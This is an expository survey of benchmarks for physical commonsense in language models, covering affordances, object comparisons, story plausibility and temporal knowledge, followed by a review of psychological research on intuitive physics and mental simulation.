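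Some of these affordances are hardly affordances in Gibson's sense, because they don't depend on who is acting. A glass breaks on the pavement whoever drops it, so "breakable" is a property of the glass that shows only when something happens to it. Whether an object can be grasped does depend on the hand, and PROST's version of grasping, moving a pile of something across a room, at least specifies that the person has only one hand to use.

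The models did badly. With four options, guessing gets 25%. Of the models tested on all ten concepts, the best was Google's ALBERT with 31.8%, and the worst was a small GPT-2 with 23.6%. UnifiedQA, a model trained on several sets of reading and science questions, scored 46.7% on the nine concepts it was tested on, with 81.4% on breaking and only about 25% on grasping.

The pattern of mistakes was more revealing than the averages. T5, another Google model, answered correctly 52.4% of the time when the correct object came first in the scene and 1.9% of the time when it came third. One version of RoBERTa scored almost 90 points higher on one wording of the breaking question than on its opposite, though a person who knows that glass breaks can answer both. The model probably favoured the same objects whether the question was about the most or the least breakable. Training UnifiedQA on PIQA made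 it worse at PROST, which is consistent with the suspicion that models learned PIQA's style of question along with whatever physics it contains.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues call PROST's questions trivial for humans. They report no human score, but nine people checked the underlying facts, agreeing completely on the order of weights and sizes and 94.6% of the time on the affordances. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also predicted that much more text would bring only marginal improvements, which now looks no more reliable than the prediction by Forbes and colleagues. PROST is mostly of historical interest. Its facts are so few and so familiar that a system can memorize them all, and much of its difficulty in 2021 seems to have come from the wording and order of the questions.

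NEWTON, which Yi Wang, Jiafei Duan and colleagues published in 2023, is a much larger test of attributes, with questions made from a big collection of object-attribute pairs. Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) compare benchmarks in *CreativityBench* and classify NEWTON as testing attributes but not affordances. They find that neither NEWTON nor PROST covers creative tool use or requires reasoning about the parts of an object.

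### Hiding the object

A model that reads the word "knife" can answer "cutting" without considering that knives are sharp. *AFFORDANCE 20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to prevent this by not naming the object. It is a version of Twenty Questions, with 1,009 games built from 454 objects and 59 affordances.

In each game, the model under test is given eight possible affordances, such as "pierce through" or "conduct heat", and must identify the one that fits a hidden object. It may ask up to 20 yes/no questions about material, shape, size and surface. It may ask whether the object is metal, but not whether it is a tool or whether people cut with it. A second model checks that the questions follow these rules, and another copy of that second model, which is told what the object is, answers them. One wrong guess ends the game.

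To make the game possible, Jiang and colleagues dropped affordances that depend on circumstances, such as being a gift, and those that depend on hidden machinery. For example, nobody can tell from a microwave's shape that it heats food. The remaining affordances are close to uses that follow from an object's physical make-up, with an ordinary adult user again assumed.

Five people played a 30% sample of the games and won 64.2% on average. The table compares them with some of the 15 models.

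| Player | Games won (%) | Average questions in won games |
|---|---|---|
| People | 64.2 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.9 | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.3 | 16.9 |
| GPT-5 | 35.5 | 14.5 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 27.4 | 15.1 |
| Fixed list of 20 questions | 24.8 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 18.4 | 14.5 |

A random guess would win one game in eight. Most of the smaller models did about as well as the fixed list, a simple program that asks the same 20 questions in every game and then guesses from the answers. The strongest models tested predate the late-2026 frontier, so newer ones may do better.

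Models did best on affordances that follow from one property. They identified "conduct heat" in 55.2% of the games that tested it, since knowing whether an object is metal is nearly enough to decide, and "transmit light" in 51.4%. They identified "sink in water" in only 3.8%, which is worse than guessing. Whether something sinks depends on its material, whether it is hollow and whether it soaks up water. "Hang from above" was also hard, at 10.6%, because an object can hang by a hook, a ring or a strap.

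The models' questions also became less useful as the game went on. Models usually asked about material first and then shape, and for about five turns the answers narrowed down the options. Later answers hardly changed the odds. In one game with a hidden knife, a model had enough evidence for "pierce through" after five questions but still guessed wrong.

To check that hiding the object's name mattered, Jiang and colleagues turned 295 of the games into ordinary multiple-choice questions that included the name. Models then chose the right affordance 54.6% to 75.6% of the time. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two versions to recall. Recall probably explains some of it, but the game also requires a model to choose good questions and draw conclusions from the answers, so a model that is poor at Twenty Questions will lose even if it understands objects well. A fairer comparison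 would list all the object's properties and leave out only its name.

The game is also somewhat noisy, because the model that answers the questions agreed with people on only 93.4% of a sample of 300. If its errors were independent, almost two in three 15-question games would contain at least one wrong answer. Many of these errors were probably harmless. When Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5 answer the questions instead, no model's score moved by more than 2.6 points, so wrong answers don't seem to explain the gap between models and people.

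They also gave the models written rules about what makes a use possible, for example that an object can pierce if it has a pointed, thin and rigid part. The rules covered about two thirds of the games. Scores rose by an average of 17.7 points where the rules covered the right answer and fell by 25.0 where they didn't, partly because models favoured options that came with a rule. But the rules helped even when five of the seven wrong options also had rules, so some models apparently lacked the knowledge that links properties to uses, or failed to apply it without a reminder.

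### Finding the right part

Qian and colleagues keep the object names and look for unusual uses. In their example, someone without a proper tool uses the rigid, sharp tip of a key to open a sealed box. The person has to think of the tip rather than the key's usual use in locks.

One database, written by GPT-5.2, covers 3,816 household objects divided into 26,238 parts, and lists the properties of each part and some 157,000 affordances. The affordances come with conditions, so a piece of glass can cut something only if the glass is broken first and the thing is softer than glass. The database also separates lasting properties from temporary states, so an empty vacuum cleaner bag can store things and a full one can serve as a cushion. These conditions and states restore much of what the simpler definition of affordance left out, but not the differences between agents.

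For each of about 14,000 tasks, GPT-5.2 wrote a story in which one affordance would be the best solution. An AI model then checked that no other part or object in the scene would work better. The model under test gets the story and a list of objects with the properties of every part, and must name the object and part to use and describe how to use them.

On average, the ten models chose the right object 51% of the time, but both the right object and the right part only 19% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B did best, with 62% and 26%. GPT-5.2 scored 52% and 18%, although it had written the tasks. Objects in the database have about seven parts each, so picking a part of the right object at random would be correct about one time in seven. When the models chose the right object, they also chose the right part more than one time in three, so they did use the information about parts, though not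 very well.

Models did worst on rare uses and better on unconventional but natural ones. Adding more objects to the scene made the tasks harder. When models had to ask for the descriptions one at a time, Qwen3-32B fell from 25% to 7%, and GPT-5.2 averaged only 2.6 turns before it finished. Most models settled on an idea early and didn't look further.

The scoring accepts only one answer per task, which is a serious weakness in a test of creativity, and the 19% probably understates what the models can do. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rated the feasibility of the proposed actions out of 5. GPT-5.2's actions averaged 4.39 when it chose the right object and part, and 4.30 when it chose the wrong object, so many of its wrong answers may have been workable ways to open the box. In direct comparisons, the judge rated the official solution better more than 95% of the time, but it had been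 given the notes explaining why that solution was best. The main results include no human score, so it is hard to know how many people would have thought of the intended part.

### Recalling a use and inferring one

A correct answer looks the same whether a system remembered it or worked it out, so a test can separate the two only by what information it gives and withholds. Even then the separation is never complete, since someone who wedges a shoe under a door still has to remember that rubber grips. It makes sense to call an answer inferred when the system has no memory of the whole answer and has to put it together from smaller facts.

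| Test | What the system gets | Is recall enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbes and colleagues, objects to uses | An object's name and a verb | Yes |
| Forbes and colleagues, uses to properties | A use and a property | Seldom, because people rarely write the link down |
| Glenberg and Robertson's scenarios | A goal and an odd substitute | Not for the whole use, when the scenarios were new |
| PROST | Four named objects and an event | Yes |
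| NEWTON | Objects and attributes | Probably, for most of it |
| AFFORDANCE20Q | Eight uses and answers about a hidden object | Only for general rules, such as that metal conducts heat |
| CreativityBench | A goal, named objects and the properties of their parts | Probably, for the commoner uses |

Glenberg and Robertson put all their scenarios on a public website in 2000, so the scenarios may be in the training data of models trained on the web. Models do worse on rare uses in CreativityBench, as one would expect if they were partly relying on memorized text, although rare uses may also be harder to infer.

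AFFORDANCE20Q has the best protection against recall. Jiang and colleagues asked four models to name the hidden object after games they had won, and each succeeded only 3.5% to 9.2% of the time. So the models hadn't usually guessed "knife" and then remembered what knives are for.

In a further check on 30 games, Jiang and colleagues changed the object's properties so that a different affordance became correct, for instance by making a blade soft and flexible. The models won about as often as before and seldom chose the old answer. This is mildly encouraging, but 30 games is a small sample, and a model that never learns that the object is a blade has little reason to choose the old answer.

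A harder question would keep an object's familiar name but change its material. Glenberg and Robertson mention such a case in passing: Erik can't dry his feet with his glasses, unless he is wearing a huge pair carved out of sponge. Readers see at once that the sponge glasses would work, and they could not have remembered that answer. None of the tests in the table has a large set of questions like this.

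## Physical and temporal relations

Many everyday physical facts involve at least two objects or moments, not just the properties and uses of one object. For example, a lid fits a jar, a rug lies under a table, and pasta goes into the pot after the water boils. Chang and Arnett's definition of physical commonsense covers such relations, but Bisk and colleagues' definition does not.

Comparisons such as "larger" and "heavier" add the least to a definition based on single objects, because someone who knows roughly what a brick and a feather weigh also knows which is heavier. Arrangement adds more, because even a complete description of a mug and a table doesn't include whether the mug is on the table, under it or in a cupboard. Fitting inside is somewhere in between, because it depends on the sizes of both objects and on which way round one of them goes.

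Temporal order is a relation between steps rather than objects, and it matters because steps change things. Each step has preconditions, the states that must already hold for it to work, and produces resulting states. Pouring soup out of a tin requires an open tin and leaves an empty one. A plan works if each step's preconditions hold when the step begins, whether they held from the start or an earlier step produced them.

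### The strawberry as a chain of states

One PIQA question that RoBERTa got wrong is about how to remove strawberry stems quickly and easily. The answer depends on both arrangement and order. The two solutions are to push a straw through the centre of the strawberry until the stem pops off, and they differ only in whether the straw goes in from the top or the bottom.

The straw is equally narrow and stiff in both answers, the flesh is equally soft, and the stem is just as firmly attached. Both answers also end with the stem off, so the reader has to check whether that result would really follow.

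| | Straw goes in at the bottom | Straw goes in at the top |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | The straw touches the tip of the fruit, and the stem is at the far end | The straw touches the stem and leaves |
| During the push | The soft flesh gives way | The straw presses the stem against the fruit |
| When the straw reaches the stem | The stem has the straw beneath it and only air above it | The stem has the straw above it and flesh beneath it |
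| Result | The stem comes off | The stem stays on or goes down into the fruit |

For the strawberry's stem to pop off, the straw must be underneath it and nothing can block the stem from above. Only one of the two procedures produces that arrangement, and a list of the properties of straws and strawberries would not show which one.

The item is imperfect because a wide straw pushed in from the top might also remove the stem, by cutting out the plug of fruit around it. "Top" also depends on a convention, since strawberries hang from their stems but often sit on a plate with the leaves down. Still, most people would picture the fruit with its stem at the top and see the answer.

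### Larger and heavier

Researchers tried to teach computers physical comparisons before PIQA. In *Verb Physics*, Forbes and Choi (2017) looked for a way around reporting bias, the tendency to leave obvious facts unstated. People rarely write that a house is bigger than the person who lives in it, but they do write sentences like "Tyler entered his house", which implies that the house is bigger than Tyler. Likewise, if someone threw something, the thrower was probably larger and heavier than the object, and slower than it at the moment of the throw.

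Forbes and Choi chose 100 common verbs and derived 813 sentence patterns from them, such as "x threw y". They also collected 3,656 pairs of objects that occur together in such patterns. Online workers compared the two things in each pattern and each pair by size, weight, strength (durability), rigidness and speed. At least two of three workers agreed in about 90% of cases.

The system was a network of estimates, each giving the probabilities that one side of a pattern or a pair of objects was greater than, less than or similar to the other. If a large collection of text showed that people throw basketballs, the network linked the estimate for "x threw y" to the estimate for people and basketballs and pushed the two towards the same answer. Other links joined similar verbs, similar objects, and related dimensions such as size and weight. The researchers then added a few human judgements, and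 the probabilities spread along the links. Given that people are bigger than basketballs, the network could infer that throwers are bigger than what they throw, and therefore that people are bigger than other things they throw.

The network was right on 70% of new object pairs, compared with 66% for a simple classifier that used only word vectors and 51% for always giving the most common answer. On new sentence patterns, the figures were 75%, 66% and 44%. But the network beat the classifier only when it also had 20% of the human judgements of the other type, for example judgements about patterns when the task was to compare objects. With 5% of them, it did no better than the classifier.

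Some sentence patterns don't imply any fixed relation. People stop a fly with a swatter, which is heavier than the fly, but they stop a car with a brake, which is much lighter than the car.

Elazar, Mahabal and colleagues (2019), in *How Large Are Lions?*, found bigger problems when they checked 100 of the object comparisons themselves. They agreed with the original label for only 57 and thought 47 were not comparable. The dataset included whether a father is bigger than clothes and whether a friend is stronger than a bed. They asked new workers to review 7,322 comparisons and threw out 59.5% of them, either because the objects weren't comparable or because the workers disagreed.

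Nearly 96% of the test questions involved an object that also appeared in the training questions. When Elazar and colleagues split the data again without this overlap, the accuracy of the best system at the time fell from 76% to about 70%.

PROST (Aroca-Ouellette et al.) contrasts physical reasoning, which it calls objective, with social reasoning, which depends on norms. Physical reasoning does seem objective when the question is whether a lion is bigger than a wolf, but some questions about two physical things have no answer. A benchmark that includes them partly measures how well a system guesses what the crowd workers were thinking.

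Elazar and colleagues used a program to search billions of English web pages for numbers with units. It converted them to standard units and recorded which words occurred nearby, skipping sentences with words like "not". This gave a range of values for each object, so to decide whether a lion is heavier than a wolf, the program compared their median weights.

This program had never seen an example comparison, but it answered 80% of the cleaned-up questions from *Verb Physics* correctly, compared with 87% for the best trained system. It beat that system by 62% to 57% on a new set of comparisons, and by 87.7% to 85.8% on an older set about the sizes of 41 objects. Reporting bias also caused an error in one of its numerical estimates. People usually write about alfalfa in the quantities that farmers harvest, so the program estimated its weight in tons, far above that of a watermelon.

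These results are now of historical interest. Researchers have since tested language models directly on such questions, for example in *POSQA* (2023), a test about the sizes of physical objects. The earlier work on comparisons is mainly useful today as a warning about how to choose comparisons.

### Finding where a story goes wrong

A two-answer question like the one about strawberries can't show whether a system followed the chain of states. Storks, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Tiered Reasoning for Intuitive Physics*, built the TRIP benchmark to check this. It consists of short stories about things people do at home, and the paper uses "intuitive physics" as another name for physical commonsense.

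Online workers wrote 675 plausible stories of about five simple sentences each, describing concrete actions, not mental ones such as thinking or liking. Other workers then replaced one sentence in each story to make it physically unrealistic, which gave 1,472 implausible versions. The new sentence had to make sense by itself, which ruled out "Tom ate the spoon", so a system has to read the rest of the story to find the problem.

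In one story Ann sits in a chair, unplugs the telephone, picks up a pencil and opens a book. In one version she then writes in the book, and in the other she hears the telephone ring. The system has three tasks:

1. Choose the plausible story, which is the one where Ann writes in the book.
2. Find the two sentences that conflict in the other story. These are sentence 2, where Ann unplugs the telephone, and sentence 5, where it rings.
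3. Name the physical states behind the conflict. After sentence 2 the telephone has no power, and sentence 5 requires it to have power.

A reader who pictures a mobile phone on its charger would see nothing wrong with either story, so even this example depends on a particular kind of telephone.

For the third task, Storks and colleagues labelled people and objects in every sentence with 20 attributes, such as whether something is open, wet, solid, in pieces or connected to power. They recorded the values before and after each sentence to capture its preconditions and resulting states. Accuracy is the share of examples where the system chooses the correct story. Consistency is the share where it also finds the conflicting sentences, and verifiability is the share where it gets the states right too. A system that reaches the answer by reasoning should have similar scores on all three.

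RoBERTa chose the right story in 72.9% of the examples. It chose the right story and found the conflicting sentences in only 19.1%, and it did both and named the right states in 9.1%. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, since an answer failed if even one of the states RoBERTa named was wrong. But guessing would have found the conflict in 10.7% of the examples, so RoBERTa was not far ahead.

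When Storks and colleagues trained BERT to choose the right story as well as do the other tasks, it chose correctly in 78.3% of the validation examples but found the conflict in only 2.8%. When they trained it on just the other tasks, it chose correctly in 73.9% and found the conflict in 28.0%. RoBERTa reached 97% accuracy when they trained it only to choose the story. They suspect that such training teaches systems to use superficial clues. One possible clue is a slight difference in style, since a different person wrote the sentence that spoils the story.

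In 31.1% of the validation examples, RoBERTa also predicted correct states for the two conflicting sentences but did not identify the conflict. For example, a model could correctly predict that a telephone has no power after one sentence and that it needs power to ring in another, but miss the conflict between them.

By 2023 the best systems had almost perfect accuracy on TRIP. According to *From Heuristic to Analytic* (2023), however, their consistency was at most 77.3% and their verifiability at most 32.4%.

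### The Italian and Basque versions

GITA is an Italian benchmark modelled on TRIP, with 356 stories written by a professional linguist. In *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects*, Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri (2026) translated GITA into Basque by hand and named the result BasPhyCo. They also used Latxa, a language model with extra training in Basque, to convert the translation into the Western dialect of Basque.

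The table shows scores for the two strongest of the eight models tested, the 70-billion-parameter versions of Latxa and Meta's Llama 3.1.

| Stories | Model | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Verifiability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Llama | 87.6 | 65.3 | 36.4 |
| Italian | Latxa | 86.0 | 60.3 | 40.2 |
| Standard Basque | Llama | 84.8 | 47.7 | 26.8 |
| Standard Basque | Latxa | 81.5 | 48.1 | 30.5 |
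| Western Basque | Llama | 74.2 | 35.6 | 17.6 |
| Western Basque | Latxa | 80.3 | 46.9 | 28.0 |

These figures aren't directly comparable with those from TRIP, because the models judged one story at a time instead of choosing between two. About two thirds of the stories are implausible, so a model that called every story implausible would be 67% accurate. Several of the smaller models did no better than that. All eight models predate the strongest ones of 2026, which would probably score higher.

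The physics of the stories is nearly the same in all three versions, but Llama's verifiability in Western Basque is less than half of what it is in Italian. A low score can therefore mean that a model has trouble with the language rather than the physics. Latxa's scores hardly fell between standard and Western Basque, which Bengoetxea and colleagues attribute to its training in Basque. That may be right, but Latxa also generated the Western version, which probably made the text easier for it. The conversion also introduced some errors, including invented words such as "totame" for "tomate" (tomato).

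GITA and BasPhyCo have two types of implausible story. In one plausible story, George fills a glass with water, puts it in the microwave and turns the microwave on. The water gets hot, and he adds a tea bag. One implausible version replaces a sentence so that the water gets cold. Another swaps the first two sentences, so that George puts the glass in the microwave and then fills it.

Swapped stories resemble the strawberry question because they contain the same sentences and objects as the plausible story, and only the order differs. They were also harder than stories with a replaced sentence. In standard Basque, Llama found the conflicting sentences in 32.0% of swapped stories, compared with 64.1% of those with a replacement. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) reports the same pattern for GITA.

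Bengoetxea and colleagues conclude that models reason less well when only the order is wrong, but the microwave example suggests another explanation. Water can't get cold in a running microwave, but someone with a jug could fill a glass that is already inside one, if awkwardly. If other stories with a swapped order are also odd rather than impossible, some of the models' mistakes on them are reasonable judgements.

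Latxa's results also varied by the state that caused the conflict. Averaged over the three versions, it fully explained 47% of the 12 stories about temperature but only 9% of the 33 about location. Location concerns where one thing is in relation to others, so the low score fits RoBERTa's near-chance results on "top" and "bottom" in PIQA. The number of stories is small, though, and Latxa did even worse on whether something is edible.

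### Physical order and customary time

Ice everywhere has to warm up to its melting point before it melts. People eat dinner after lunch, often around six or seven in the evening, but many people in Madrid eat at ten. Both are everyday knowledge about time, but only the order of warming and melting depends on how matter behaves.

In *"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"*, Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues (2019) introduced MC-TACO, a benchmark that tests knowledge of how long events take, in what order they happen, at what time, how often, and whether a state lasts. Workers wrote questions about a given sentence, and a program produced more candidate answers by changing numbers and words. Four workers then labelled each answer as likely or unlikely, and Zhou and colleagues kept only the answers on which all four agreed. The benchmark has 1,893 questions and 13,225 answers.

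The best system in the original paper, a version of BERT, labelled every answer correctly for 42.7% of the questions, compared with 75.8% for a person. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example to measure how often GPT models give inconsistent answers (*Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025).

The copy of MC-TACO on Hugging Face includes several questions about a cake left in the oven too long and one about a road after a summer rainstorm.

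| Question | Likely | Unlikely | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long would the cake be left in the oven? | | 2 seconds, 18 hours, 20 days | Heat and batter |
| What time would you put the cake in the oven? | Noon, 2 p.m., 3 p.m. | Midnight, 2 a.m., 3 a.m. | Habit |
| How often do you leave cakes in the oven too long? | Rarely, every few weeks | Every minute | Mostly habit |
| Was the road wet the next sunny day? | No | Yes | Evaporation |

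One way to separate physical limits on time from customary ones is to imagine that people's customs change and everything else stays the same. If everyone baked at night, 3 a.m. would become a likely time to put a cake in the oven, as it already is for many professional bakers, but two seconds would still be too short to bake it.

Web data collected by Elazar and colleagues suggests that this distinction affects measurements too. Their collection treats prices and times of day as quantities alongside mass and length. People in India judged only 58% of the price ranges typical, compared with 76% for people in the United States. For example, the Indian workers said a suit could not cost between $1,000 and $10,000, while the Americans all said it could. People in two countries are much less likely to disagree about how heavy a suit is.

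Under a strict definition of physical commonsense, a benchmark should include questions about the order and duration of physical steps but not questions about customary times. A broad definition could include both, but part of the score would then measure how well a system knows one community's schedule.

MC-TACO's five categories don't separate physical knowledge about time from knowledge of habits and conventions. The questions about typical times and frequency, 804 of the 1,893, seem to be mostly about habits. But the duration category covers both baking, which depends on heat, and going to college, which depends on how universities organise their degrees and takes about four years according to Zhou and colleagues. The order category is also mixed, since unlocking a door before opening it is a physical requirement, while eating dessert after the main course is a custom.

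Some single questions are mixed as well. One MC-TACO question is whether the cake would still be in the oven the next day, and the right answer is no. A cake could physically stay in an oven overnight, but people take it out to eat it, and to keep it from burning if the oven is still on. A physical benchmark could instead include a question about what the cake would look like after a night in a hot oven.

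## The line with intuitive physics and mental simulation

Anyone who knows about cakes and ovens can say what a cake looks like after a night in a hot oven, but a person has to look at the plates piled in a sink to say whether they are about to topple. Predicting this takes intuitive physics, and many psychologists think people do it by mental simulation, running a rough model of the scene in the mind.

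Benchmark papers differ on how closely intuitive physics and physical commonsense are related. This is hard to settle without the findings of psychologists, who still disagree about mental simulation.

### Running the scene forward

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the brain builds models of the world and tries things out on them, much as an engineer tests a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge. Seventy years later, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, made a testable version of this idea. They proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine", similar to the software that makes objects fall and collide in video games. It would work roughly like this:

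1. The person looks at the scene and forms a rough estimate of where each object is and how heavy it is.
2. The engine picks one possible version of the scene, with each object slightly out of place and perhaps a small push from a breeze or a bump.
3. It moves this version forward in short time steps, using approximate rules for gravity, friction and collisions.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 a few times, starting from a slightly different version each time.
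5. It averages the results, and this average is the person's judgement.

Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, a chapter by supporters of the account, write a single time step as

$$s_{t+1} \sim \Phi(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the scene at time $t$, $\Phi$ is the engine, and the sign $\sim$ means that the next state is a random draw, because the engine is uncertain about things like how a collision will turn out. After $k$ runs, the judgement is

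$$J = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} Q\big(s^{(i)}_{\text{end}}\big)$$

where $Q$ is the question the person wants to answer about the final scene of each run. If $Q$ is 1 when the glass falls off the table and 0 when it doesn't, $J$ is the share of runs in which the glass falls.

Suppose a cube 10 cm wide sits on another of the same size, with its centre only 1 cm inside the lower cube's edge. It will stay there, but only just. Battaglia and colleagues' model fitted people best when the error in each block's position had a standard deviation of 20% of the block's shorter side, which is 2 cm here. The error in one cube's position relative to the other is then about 2.8 cm. The upper cube falls in the roughly 36% of simulations that place it more than 1 cm too far out (ignoring pushes and errors in other directions). Someone who judged stability this way would therefore think the stable cube might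 well fall.

Battaglia and colleagues showed 13 people 60 towers, each a random stack of ten blocks. People saw each tower six times and rated how likely it was to fall on a scale from 1 to 7. For this question, the model's judgement was the average proportion of blocks that fell across its simulation runs. If five runs ended with 0, 3, 3, 4 and 10 fallen blocks, the judgement would be 20 out of 50, or 0.4, although blocks fell in four of the five runs.

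The model's judgements correlated with people's average ratings at 0.92. Predictions from exact physics, with no uncertainty about positions or pushes, correlated at only 0.64. One delicately balanced tower would have stood, but people rated it among the most likely to fall, as the model did. This is good evidence that uncertainty about the scene affects people's judgements. Battaglia and colleagues estimated from the variation in people's answers that a judgement rests on only three to seven simulation runs. With the two cubes, five runs would usually produce one, two or three falls, so the same person could judge the risk to be 20% one time and 60% the next.

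The correlation of 0.92 is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose the model's two settings to fit the same 60 towers. They then kept those settings and asked ten people which way similar towers would fall. The model's answer was within 45 degrees of people's average answer for 89% of the towers, compared with 25% for guessing. In another experiment, where some blocks were ten times as heavy as others, the correlation was 0.80, and it dropped to 0.63 for a version of the model that ignored weight. Rules based on visible features such as a tower's height did worse than the model in every experiment. The main weakness is that most of the experiments had only ten to thirteen participants, whose answers the researchers averaged before comparing them with the model's.

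*Mind Games*, a 2017 paper by Ullman, Spelke and colleagues, took the comparison with video games further. It suggested that the mind uses shortcuts similar to those of game programmers, who also have to produce believable physics quickly on limited hardware. For example, the mind might give objects simplified shapes and track only the few that are moving and matter for the question.

Ullman (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Intuitive Physics*, explains that for a process to be a simulation, each intermediate step has to correspond to a state the world would pass through. Someone who mentally topples a tower imagines it half-fallen along the way, while someone who uses the rule "if it's tall, it'll fall" goes straight from the tower's height to the answer. The rule is quicker but less reliable, and it doesn't predict which way the blocks will go.

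### Shaken boxes and eels

In *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, Davis and Marcus (2015) accept that people sometimes simulate but argue that simulation is a small part of physical reasoning. Many of their examples are questions that people answer easily but that would be hard to answer by simulation.

If someone puts some objects in a box, closes it and shakes it hard, the objects will still be inside. Simulating this takes more work if there are more objects, their shapes are odd or the shaking is violent. But the rule that an object in a closed container stays there gives the answer immediately. By the same rule, an eel in a closed tank will stay there. To simulate that, a person would need to know how eels swim, and most people don't. Someone on the way to buy a dining table knows that they can't take it home on a bicycle, even though they haven't chosen a table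 to simulate.

Davis and Marcus also mention cutting tools. An ordinary household has about a dozen kinds, including graters, peelers, scissors and saws, and most people know what happens when someone uses the wrong one, such as scissors on firewood. They doubt that the engineering literature has good models for most of these tools. If experts can't simulate them, it seems unlikely that everyone who uses them does so mentally.

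This last example is about affordances and could easily be a PIQA question. The eel and table examples are also close to PIQA questions, since answering them doesn't require the details of a particular scene. So Davis and Marcus's case is strongest for the kind of knowledge that benchmarks like PIQA test. It is weaker for towers, where the details matter and the rules tried so far do worse.

An experiment by supporters of simulation shows that people don't rely on simulation alone. Participants watched a ball bounce around a table and continually predicted which of two targets it would reach first. A simulation model fitted most of their answers. But on some tables, the walls meant that the ball could reach only one of the targets first, and people knew the answer much sooner than the model predicted. They had apparently worked it out from the table's layout without simulating the ball's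 path.

Another objection is that people make large, systematic errors about balance beams, even though a balance beam obeys the same physics as a tower of blocks and the procedure that generated the towers could have produced one. Davis and Marcus report that errors in perceiving objects' positions can't account for these mistakes. People also do badly when asked to draw the path of a pendulum's weight after someone cuts the string, but do well when asked to place a bucket to catch it. A theory that people have a good physics engine has to explain why they use it for the bucket and not for the drawing.

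Davis and Marcus add an anecdote from the psychologist Rebecca Lawson, an experienced diver. Lawson went to fetch weight belts from a boat, put one on, took another in each hand, jumped into the harbour and sank straight to the bottom. Lawson knew what weight belts are for. The story is awkward both for the idea that people constantly simulate what is about to happen and for the idea that they constantly consult what they know, so it doesn't favour either side much.

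Finally, people's answers alone don't show how they reached them. Someone could predict the same path for the pendulum by simulating it or by using a formula. Older studies made more use of response times. In one, people judged whether marks on two interlocking gears would meet when the gears turned. People who visualised the turning took longer when the gears had further to turn, while the time hardly changed for people who compared distances along the rims. Davis and Marcus consider the newer work a step backward because it relies almost entirely on which answers people give.

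### The cannonball and the sphere

If someone judges probabilities by counting runs of a mental simulation, the judgements should obey the laws of probability, however crude the simulation is. For example, every run in which a bolt comes loose and a tube bends is also a run in which a bolt comes loose, so the runs with both events can't outnumber the runs with a loose bolt.

Ludwin-Peery and colleagues, including Davis, tested this in *Broken Physics* (2020). Sixty people watched 0.7-second clips in which a pink sphere falls towards a hole in a field while a cannonball flies across and may hit the sphere. They saw each important clip twice, with other clips in between. One time they rated the chance that the sphere would end up on the grass, and the other time the chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass. The average rating was 37.4% for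 the sphere ending up on the grass and 44.7% for the cannonball hitting it and the sphere then ending up on the grass.

This is the conjunction fallacy, which psychologists had already found in judgements about people, illnesses and natural disasters. The difference was about the same, 7.2 points, in a second experiment with 180 people and three wordings of the question, which makes it less likely that people misunderstood the question. A third experiment found the error in three other kinds of scene, including a still picture of a tower with a block of unknown weight. There the gap was 4.8 points. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* reports that some other kinds of scene don't produce the error.

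Using only a few runs would not produce the same mistake in experiment after experiment. People answered the two questions separately, presumably with a new set of runs each time, so one person using five runs per question might well give a higher number for the conjunction by chance. But chance differences would occur in both directions and cancel out over many people and clips.

### Replies to the critics

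Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, answered that people do simulate but sometimes leave things out. The question about the grass doesn't mention the cannonball, so some people may forget to include it and imagine the sphere dropping straight into the hole. Everyone includes the cannonball when answering the question about the hit, because that question mentions it.

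In their formula, $G$ means that the sphere lands on the grass, $H$ that the cannonball hits it, and $S$ that the person includes the cannonball. The predicted rating for the grass alone is

$$p(G) = p(S)\,\big[p(H)\,p(G \mid H) + (1-p(H))\,p(G \mid \neg H)\big] + (1-p(S))\,p(G \mid \neg H)$$

The bracketed part is the correct probability, and the last part is what a person gets by leaving the cannonball out. The predicted rating for the hit and the grass together is just $p(H)\,p(G \mid H)$.

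Suppose the sphere starts directly above the hole, so that it can't reach the grass without a hit. A hit is 80% likely, and a hit puts the sphere on the grass 90% of the time. The probability that the sphere is hit and lands on the grass is then 0.72, which is also the true probability that it lands on the grass. Bass and colleagues found that their formula fitted people best when $p(S)$ was 0.87. The predicted rating for the grass alone is therefore 0.87 × 0.72, or about 0.63, which is nine points below the true probability.

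A follow-up experiment tested the formula on 60 new people with 15 scenes, varying where the sphere started and how directly the cannonball was heading for it. The formula predicted when the error would appear, with a correlation of 0.91 between the predicted and actual gaps. Averaged across all 15 scenes, people correctly rated the conjunction lower than the grass alone, by 5.9 points, but in the four scenes most like the original ones they rated it 9 points higher. So the original experiment had mostly used scenes where leaving out the cannonball matters.

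This explains the cannonball results well, but it supports simulation less than it might seem to. Bass and colleagues got the probabilities on the right-hand side of the formula by asking the same people to rate them, not by running a physics engine. The formula would work just as well for someone who estimated those probabilities with rules of thumb and sometimes forgot about the cannonball. The results show that people neglect an object when nobody mentions it, but not how they reason about the objects they remember. People also made the error in some scenes where the formula predicted little or none. Bass and colleagues didn't test the other scenes, such as the standing tower, where it is less clear what a person would leave out.

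Defenders of the simulation account usually reply to the classic mistakes, such as those about pendulums, by arguing that diagrams and requests for explanation prompt a different, more abstract kind of reasoning. Smith and colleagues make this argument, which fits the finding that people do better with buckets than with drawings. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* takes a similar view. The argument protects the simulation account by narrowing it, but the account then needs a way to predict which tasks people will simulate, and Davis and Marcus complained that it had none.

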